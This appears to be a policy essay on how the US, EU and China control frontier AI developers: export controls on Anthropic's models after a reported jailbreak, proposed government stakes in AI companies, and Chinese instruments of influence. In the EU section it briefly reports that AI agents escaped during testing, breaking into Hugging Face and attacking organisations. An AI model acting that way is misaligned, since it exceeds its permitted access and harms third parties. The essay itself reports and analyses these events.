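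Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

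Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic later drafted a bill.

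On the Amazon report, the evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If a Chinese model can do this, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not protect anyone from that technique. These tests come from the company whose product is in question, although it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged the safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

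Officials may have had the larger worry that someone would soon find a better jailbreak. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He was answering a question about whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order (S&P Global, 2026).

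In March the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and in June the Commerce Department penalised it for restricting them too little. Each position can be defended separately, but together they make it hard for foreign governments to predict what Washington will use its control for.

### How access returned, and why OpenAI waited

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days.

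Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its promises, according to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

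Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had filed to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion, and buyers would not like that officials could switch off its best product. So within three weeks the government obtained much of the early access that the executive order had made voluntary.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to partners the government approved. OpenAI released it to about 20 companies the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the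 arrangement as voluntary but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI complied at once with a similar request, which carried more weight because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Kessler said openly in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary path. The United States still had no formal licensing regime, but a developer would have been reckless to act as though it could ignore the government's requests.

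### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau can send such a letter without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments, and it had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, do not have to approve these letters.

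The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered foreigners of every nationality, so users from countries such as Denmark also needed a licence.

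The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of the rule on deemed exports. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. The reasoning is that the person can take the knowledge home. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, but the order did apply to foreign researchers at Anthropic on temporary visas, even if their job was to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

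However, the rule covers ordinary users only if using a model counts as releasing it. When someone uses a model, their question goes to a data centre and an answer comes back, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce was probably stretching the law. The bureau explained in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also treated the remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

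Commerce could reply that users can obtain some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts an enormous number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering object code, the version of a program that a computer runs after the programmer's source code is translated. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly work back from object code to something like the source, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why slowly copying a model through its answers should count as one.

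Rozenshtein suggests the government would do better to argue that some individual answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. But Commerce restricted two whole models rather than particular kinds of dangerous answer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

Even if officials reached the same decision, a licensing law would state in advance which models need permission, which tests they must pass and how long officials may take, and it would give a refused developer a way to appeal. Anthropic instead received a private letter about two named products, with no test for them to pass, and learned what would satisfy the government by negotiating. It could go to court, but a judgment months later is of little use to a company losing customers every day. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau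 could move towards a general rule under its existing powers by publishing the technical features that make a model subject to control.

The order's basis in export law also limits what the United States could promise abroad. Export law governs what passes to foreigners, so it gave Commerce no general power to stop Anthropic from training a larger model with American staff, or from selling Fable 5 to Americans if the company had been able to check their nationality. The United States could perhaps use a power like this for a while, if the courts accepted it, to carry out a treaty that delayed the worldwide release of a dangerous model. It would need a different legal power to carry out a treaty that set a compute threshold for training.

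### Customers without a vote

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported his remarks alongside those of European researchers, who agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond.

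Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models, since the US government can turn off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American firms. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not catch up with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts instead, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Europe would start far behind, because Mistral, the best-known European developer, had lost ground for two years and Europe lacked both large data centres and the electricity to run them.

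Röttger's plan needs the threats because a contract alone would not have helped anyone in June. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that standard terms for AI services often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier may stop the service while the customer usually keeps paying. Lawyers can negotiate better notice or a right to leave, but they cannot write a clause that obliges an American company to break American law. Only another government could do much to enforce the promise of access.

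The order shocked Britain partly because the country saw itself as a close ally of the United States. Key, in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compared Britain's dependence on American AI with its reliance on American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles. A group of European researchers and investors had just predicted that Washington would give its allies access to AI in tiers, with Britain near the top because of its intelligence partnership with the United States. The order made no exceptions. The Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement the two governments had announced earlier, was on hold and gave Britain nothing to invoke.

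In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the claim that Washington was targeting Europe. He considers the order either a reasonable response to a security problem or a clumsy one, but not a deliberate blow to allies. The facts support him on the motive. Officials objected to one company's safeguards, and foreigners were affected because export law was the quickest tool available. American customers lost the models too. This would only slightly reassure a foreign government planning its hospitals or cyber defence around such a model, since it can lose access in a dispute that has nothing to do with it.

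These reactions fit the expectation that foreign partners will seek guarantees or their own suppliers after a government shows it can reverse itself overnight, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because both Europe and Britain had begun to act before the order. Earlier in June, the Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, and Britain had recently launched a fund for domestic AI companies. The order gave supporters of these policies a vivid example. American changes to nuclear export licences had similarly annoyed allies who thought their supplies were settled.

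### Europe's own switch

Seven weeks after the order, the European Union gained powers over the same companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office says it will normally begin with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail.

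The first serious test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether any victims were in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. It had not done so by 6 December, when it said it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing, but officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

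European law comes closer than the June order to the kind of process Anthropic had asked for, because the duties are published and fines are capped. The Commission can remove an American model from the European market, but it can't make an American company supply one. Removal, its heaviest sanction, would leave European users without the model, as the US order did in June, so the Commission will probably rely mostly on fines and demands for information. Bloomberg reports that proceedings could raise tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

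The two sets of controls could also conflict. If the European powers had been in force in June, the AI Office might have demanded access to Fable 5 to evaluate the reported jailbreak, while the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreigner access without a licence. Anthropic could not have obeyed both. As governments acquire more of these powers, they will increasingly need at least an agreement on whose order takes precedence.

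### British testers and an American order

Joint testing is one of the more modest things that states might agree on, and Britain and the United States were already close to it. Both governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but three days after the launch the United States had it withdrawn from foreign users. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic policy, objects that the US government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Developers may now see less point in such reviews, because they hope to learn about governments' objections before launch and Anthropic learned of this one afterwards.

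The order, as worded, also barred the British institute's testers from the model they had helped to examine, because they are foreigners under American export law. The exemptions of 26 June went to Anthropic's staff and selected American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic promised the US government early access. The foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 went back on sale.

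Anthropic still has good reason to invite British testers, whose work it cited in its defence. But their access now depends on American consent, which the US government can withdraw without telling the British government why. This makes the institute less useful as an independent check, especially on a model the two governments disagree about. A formal agreement on common tests could partly fix this if it exempted each side's official testers from the other's export controls and required a government that acts on new evidence, such as the Amazon report, to share it immediately with the other's testers.

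## Proposals for the US government to own shares in AI companies

On 2 July 2026, a day after Fable 5 returned to all its users, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. The government had just kept two of Anthropic's models off the market without owning any of the company, so it was unclear what owning shares would add. By early December it had announced no stake in any frontier developer, but it owned shares in chip and mining companies, held a veto over some of a steelmaker's decisions and received part of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China. Those deals are the best guide to the terms an AI company might get.

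### What Washington already owns

No agency publishes a full list of the US government's stakes in companies. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found that some announced stakes were signed agreements and others were closer to term sheets. *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the deals, counted 41 companies in November, but only 15 of the deals had fully closed.

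The stake in Intel is the best known. Intel had won billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, but was still waiting for most of the money. In August 2025 the Commerce Department demanded shares in return for releasing it. A department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes quoted in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The notes emerged through a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's board and the department. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

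According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, Intel received $5.7 billion at once and issued about 275 million shares. It set aside another 159 million, which it hands over as it earns up to $3.2 billion for secure chip production. In total, the government's stake is 9.9 per cent for $8.9 billion. The department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions such as votes that could endanger the funding agreement or the company's relationship with Washington. It also holds a warrant for about 241 million more shares at $20 each. According to SAN, an American news outlet, it can use the warrant only if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories. The warrant therefore penalises Intel for giving up that control, which the government wants to prevent.

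In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and became its largest shareholder with an effective stake of 15 per cent. According to the Washington Examiner's *List* of unusual interventions, the government also agreed to buy the company's products for ten years at a guaranteed minimum price, which protects the company if market prices fall.

The golden share in US Steel brings in no money, but it has changed what the company does. When US Steel planned to stop production at its Granite City plant while continuing to pay the workers, the administration made it keep processing steel there, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*. In September 2026 the Pentagon obtained similar rights in Elmet, a tungsten producer, along with preferred shares and warrants. The Pentagon can appoint an independent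 director and a non-voting board observer, and it can reserve for defence all the production capacity it funds. Elmet also needs the Pentagon's consent for major decisions.

CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the US government allows the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue. This arrangement involves no ownership. Nvidia agreed to pay 15 per cent on its H20 chip and, in December 2025, 25 per cent on the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*.

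Nvidia is also an example of how the government can influence a company without owning shares. When the board forced out the chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, President Trump publicly urged the directors to rehire him, as The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reported. They rehired him in less than two weeks.

### Five per cent, fifty per cent or a tax

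Sam Altman first suggested a public stake to the administration in 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund". In July, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued the proposed 5 per cent stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted all the leading American developers to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. None of the other developers publicly agreed.

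Trump has been encouraging but vague. In June he described arrangements in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. In an interview published by TIME at the start of October, he was asked about Intel-style stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He rejected nationalising the companies. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates* notes that he had just presented the Intel deal as an example of asking for ownership when the government helps a company solve a problem. A developer whose model is blocked by an export control has a problem the government could solve, although nobody has reported the government asking for shares in return.

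Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time levy of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual revenue above $200 million. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would get direct payments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Sanders's office values the fund at about $7 trillion. As of July, the bill had not yet had a committee hearing.

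In July, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a government stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. *The Shareholder's Brake*, Scenarica's newsletter essay on the OpenAI offer, reports that Anthropic instead proposed a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector.

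These arrangements give the government quite different things:

| Arrangement | Say in the company's decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Intel: ordinary shares | Votes, mostly as the board recommends; no board seat | Any dividends, and gains if it sells |
| US Steel: golden share | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions; one independent director | None |
| Elmet: preferred shares and warrants | A director, an observer and consent to major decisions | Depends on the warrants and any dividends |
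| Nvidia: revenue share | None from the payment; control comes from the export licence | 15 or 25 per cent of certain sales to China |
| OpenAI's offer | Terms not settled | 5 per cent of the shares, held in a public fund |
| Sanders's bill | Half the voting shares, and board seats | Half the gains, paid to citizens |
| Anthropic's proposal | None | Tax revenue |

An ordinary shareholder of a listed company learns roughly what the company tells everyone else. A director or board observer hears about plans earlier, and at an AI company could learn of a large training run months before it starts. The US Steel and Elmet deals each let the government appoint a director, but the Intel deal does not.

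Other governments have taken or may take shares in AI companies under different circumstances. India may take a stake in Sarvam, a small domestic developer that needs money, in return for public support. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX helped lead OpenAI's investment round in March 2026, so a foreign state has a financial interest in OpenAI before the American government does. Abu Dhabi can gain from OpenAI's growth but has no legal power to stop an American training run.

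### What Congress would have to approve

Congress has expressly allowed only a few agencies to buy shares. Taylor-Kale (2026) lists the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, and adds that Congress supported In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that the CIA started. For most other deals, the administration relies on laws such as the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which earlier governments used for grants and loans. Taylor-Kale, a former assistant secretary of defence, calls this change potentially illegal. In the Intel case, the Commerce Department replies that the CHIPS Act lets it enter into such transactions "as may be necessary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

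The Commerce Department got its Intel shares in exchange for grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid, so it didn't need new money from Congress. The government wouldn't need money for OpenAI shares either if the company donated them, and officials might try a narrow deal with one company under existing law. A permanent fund for the whole industry would be harder to set up without Congress, because someone has to decide who manages it, who votes the shares and which citizens receive payments, and spending federal money requires an appropriation. Sanders's compulsory levy would need a statute and would be challenged in court.

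The bills before Congress in 2026 would settle only part of this. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act included a framework for equity investments by the executive branch, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The Senate's defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037 in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that leaves out AI developers. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed in July, 50 to 46, and the Senate had still not considered it in late September, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*.

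### Whether a shareholder would regulate less

Scenarica makes the fullest case against a government stake. A regulator of frontier models sometimes has to delay a product, which lowers the value of the company that makes it. If a six-month delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The manager of the fund holding that stake, whose duty is to earn returns, would then have to argue against the delay. Over many such decisions, Scenarica expects officials to gradually become more willing to let models through, even if none of them are corrupt.

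The amount is small compared with both the government's spending of around $7 trillion a year and the tax it collects on company profits. As the earlier break-even example implied, a 5 per cent stake adds only about four percentage points to the 21 per cent of profits that the government already collects. Scenarica therefore overstates the difference between a state that taxes companies and one that owns shares in them, since a state that taxes companies also wants them to make profits.

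But a stake could have more influence than its size suggests. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, and a company with no profits pays little or no profits tax, so a limit on training would cost the Treasury hardly any tax from OpenAI that year. The limit would lower the share price the same day, though, because the price depends on what investors expect years from now, and officials would see that loss before they saw any benefit.

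The historical evidence for this worry is only modest. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government owned most of General Motors while also setting the company's fuel-economy rules. In 2012, when the government still held some GM shares, it adopted much stricter rules. Scenarica answers that regulators and shareholders both wanted a healthy car company, whereas AI regulators must sometimes destroy some of a company's value. But fuel-economy rules also cost carmakers money, so the two cases differ less than Scenarica suggests. A better reason to be cautious about the comparison is that the government meant to sell its GM shares as soon as it could, and did so by about 2013, whereas OpenAI's fund would be permanent.

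The closest evidence from the AI industry concerns Nvidia. The government had restricted chip sales to China on security grounds, then allowed some of them in return for a share of the revenue. This is what critics of public stakes predict, but it doesn't prove that money was the motive, because officials may have wanted to allow the sales anyway. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened other chip rules. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the department now requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries. Revenue from China did not stop officials from restricting this route. But because the new rule targets indirect access through third countries, it may push Chinese customers towards direct purchases, on which the government collects its share.

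Critics also expect a government that owns shares in companies to promote them abroad. Mallaby says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel as a supplier. Intel makes chips, so its case is only an analogy for AI developers. The government already promotes AI developers without owning them. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the government would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic. They could receive faster export licences, support overseas and federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. The next day the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies to sell American AI systems to foreign buyers. If this support makes the government less willing to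 accept international limits on AI, refusing OpenAI's shares won't change that.

The Decoder warns of a different danger, that a government with shares in an AI company would be tempted to rescue it with public money. Mallaby suspects that the prospect of a rescue is part of why the idea appeals to OpenAI. He thinks a government stake would signal to investors, just before OpenAI sold shares to the public, that Washington was on the company's side.

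Supporters of public ownership can accept much of this and still argue that citizens deserve a share. Sanders argues that developers built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Mallaby describes another argument, that AI may shift income from workers to owners in a country where the bottom half of the population holds about 2.5 per cent of the wealth. Both are reasons to share the gains, but a tax can do that as well as shares can. Shares have one practical advantage, which is that they capture a rise in value that profits taxes may not reach for years. The sums are modest unless the stake is very large. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 for each American. Mallaby estimates that 5 per cent of the twelve biggest American AI companies, counting giants such as Apple, would give each citizen under 18 a single payment of just under $20,000.

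Under OpenAI's proposal, the fund would invest in diversified assets, which would reduce the conflict of interest. A fund that sold its OpenAI shares and bought a cross-section of the economy would lose little if regulators delayed one model. But Patterson points out that when a government sells a large holding, investors take it as a bad sign and the price falls. The fund would have to sell slowly, under rules that Congress set in advance, and the conflict would remain in the meantime.

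### What shares would change in treaty talks

No government has yet negotiated an AI treaty while owning part of a frontier developer, so the effects of ownership have to be inferred from the terms of the deals. If the United States and China agreed on a compute threshold for training, and investors responded by marking down American developers by a fifth, a fund with 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $8.5 billion. The $7 trillion fund in Sanders's bill would lose $1.4 trillion, or roughly $4,000 for every American, shortly after politicians had promised the public a dividend. In Putnam's terms, the fund's managers and beneficiaries would become new players at the domestic table, and their losses would shrink the set of agreements that Washington could accept.

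A government can tolerate large paper losses. The Intel stake fell from $61.7 billion on 30 June to $27.1 billion on 1 December, a drop more than four times as large as the hypothetical loss on OpenAI. The administration still calls the deal a win for taxpayers because it paid so little. Voters who had been counting on annual cheques might be less forgiving. A limit on AI development would cost an American shareholder less if it also stopped Chinese developers, so a public stake could strengthen opposition to limits on American companies alone while making a mutual agreement look comparatively attractive.

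Sanders's version would at least give the government power as well as a financial interest. With half the votes and seats on the boards, it could press developers from within to obey a limit. A 5 per cent stake on Intel's terms would not help much, because the government would usually have to vote with management, even if management opposed the treaty.

Owning a small part of a company does not give a government the right to send foreign inspectors into its data centres. The government could write that right into the purchase agreement, as the Pentagon did with reserved production capacity in its deal with Elmet. A board observer could also tell officials about incidents that the company might prefer to keep quiet. But if the Pentagon had a similar right to reserve a developer's computing power, it would bring military work into the data centres that inspectors need to see, which could make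 inspection harder.

A golden share would suit a treaty better than either stake. It could give the government a veto over training runs above an agreed size without a share of the profits. Washington obtained its golden share in US Steel as a condition of a takeover, so it might ask a developer for one in return for an approval the developer needs. But the government might not use the veto. At Granite City the administration used its powers to keep a plant running, and a government in an AI race could similarly press a developer to continue training. A treaty partner would want the treaty to require Washington to use the veto, with some penalty if it didn't.

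Rival governments may also misread a stake. On the day Intel's directors approved the deal, Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", although the contract leaves most of the government's votes to Intel's board. The Chinese government could reasonably believe him, and if he said the same of OpenAI, it might treat everything the company did as American policy. Chinese officials have already seen the US government withdraw Anthropic's models and help to bring back Nvidia's chief executive, so a purchase of shares might not change their view very much. Publishing the terms would help a little, by showing them whether the shares gave the government a veto or only dividends. Joint ownership by several governments, as with the nuclear fuel company Urenco, goes further by also giving the partners a say in the company.

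## How China directs its AI companies

The Chinese government can block the launch of an AI service, stop an engineer from leaving the country or steer a company towards particular chips, usually without owning any of the company. It developed many of these tools while regulating social media, online games and e-commerce, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* explains. As a result, Beijing controls what AI companies offer the public more tightly than what they build.

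### What each instrument reaches

Registration is the government's most systematic tool. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* calls these rules the country's first AI regulation. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after officials approved it. Under technical guidance from February 2024, developers are to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the guidance concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the e-commerce group Alibaba all run public chatbots, so registration applies to all of them. But the rules exempt models that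 a company doesn't offer to the public, so they give officials no authority over training runs.

Special management shares are the Chinese form of the golden share. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba both build leading AI models, but the state bought into the parts of each group that run news and video platforms, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such platforms.

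State investment funds buy larger stakes in AI companies. A national fund for the AI industry registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later, investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu. DeepSeek, by contrast, built its first models with money from its founder's hedge fund.

The state also supplies computing power. According to The Cairo Review essay on nationalisation, the agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pressed them to invest in it. The five-year plan for 2026–30 provides for the government to buy and lease computing services. On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet called for a stronger supply of computing power, data and algorithms, as The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reported. Supplying computing power gives officials most influence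 over developers that are short of chips, and less over Alibaba, which has its own cloud business. Officials' influence also has technical limits. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried, with official encouragement, to train a model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's when the training runs failed.

Procurement gives the Chinese government less influence over AI companies than it appears to. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Longgang district began using DeepSeek's R1 model in its offices, and many local governments did the same. They didn't need a contract with DeepSeek because anyone could download R1 for free, so the company would have lost little if they had stopped using it. Zhipu would lose more if its government customers left, because it sells more to public bodies and state enterprises.

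Limits on foreign deals and travel affect the people a developer needs most. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. Zvi noted in *AI #161 Part 2* that by March 2026 China was preventing the founders from leaving the country. Manus was not a frontier developer, since its AI agent ran on other companies' models, but the same measure would work on one. DeepSeek had reportedly collected some of its engineers' passports a year earlier.

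The Communist Party's channels to AI companies are the hardest to observe, because outsiders seldom learn what the Party asked for or whether the company agreed. The Party can use these channels to instruct any developer. Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in February 2025, and Chinese company law requires private firms to accommodate Party organisations.

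### A law for the whole life of a model

Much of this rests on administrative rules, which officials can change more easily than a statute. In May 2026 a vice minister of justice said that China would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the new rules would cover data, computing power and algorithms. They would also set safety standards for models from development to operation. Companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and would get transition periods and room to experiment in selected industries.

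Development standards could give Beijing formal authority over training, which registration does not give it. But Wang announced no compute threshold and no power to refuse a training run, so it is too early to call the plan a licensing law. The duty to disclose incidents might matter sooner, because an incident channel with Washington would depend on it. It is also significant that the agency responsible for economic growth made the announcement. In the same remarks, Wang promised that China would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030.

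### Why Beijing has little need to seize

The Cairo Review essay argues that a state with so many ways to steer its companies gains little by taking them over. After a takeover, a developer could lose engineers, commercial customers, its open research networks and its freedom to try new designs. The essay predicts that Beijing will instead build what it calls a strategic exoskeleton around the companies, made of computing platforms, standards, procurement and evaluations. This structure could become so burdensome that it slows the companies down.

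Beijing might go further if one developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious cyber, biological or political incident. It might also do so in response to a war over Taiwan, sanctions that threatened the supply of chips, or evidence that American companies had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities. Losing control over computing could have the same effect, for instance if developers trained their models in foreign data centres. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, require government access and limit the use of models overseas before any formal seizure.

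The two governments' interests partly coincide on foreign data centres. Washington tightened its chip rules in November to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and Beijing has its own reasons to dislike training that it cannot see. Neither seems to have treated this as a subject for negotiation.

### Soldiers and downloaded models

The Cairo Review essay found no evidence of deep military ties, but American officials disagree. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its list of restricted companies, saying the company's research helped modernise China's armed forces. That June, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers.

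Those records show that soldiers want to use DeepSeek's models, not that DeepSeek works for them. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on Llama, which Meta published in the United States, and nobody concluded that Meta worked for the Chinese army. A treaty partner has more reason to worry about the future, because official Chinese texts on military AI leave final authority with the state, and a Chinese company that set limits like Anthropic's would have no obvious court in which to defend them. The lack of deep ties in 2026 may therefore reflect what the armed forces have asked for so far.

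### Each side's picture of the other

Even before the June order against Fable 5, Chinese analysts could point to many ties between American AI companies and their government. A former director of the National Security Agency had joined OpenAI's board, for example. The heads of American AI companies also compare their products to nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review essay warns that a Chinese official who already believes these companies and their government are closely tied may hear such comparisons as a statement of American intentions.

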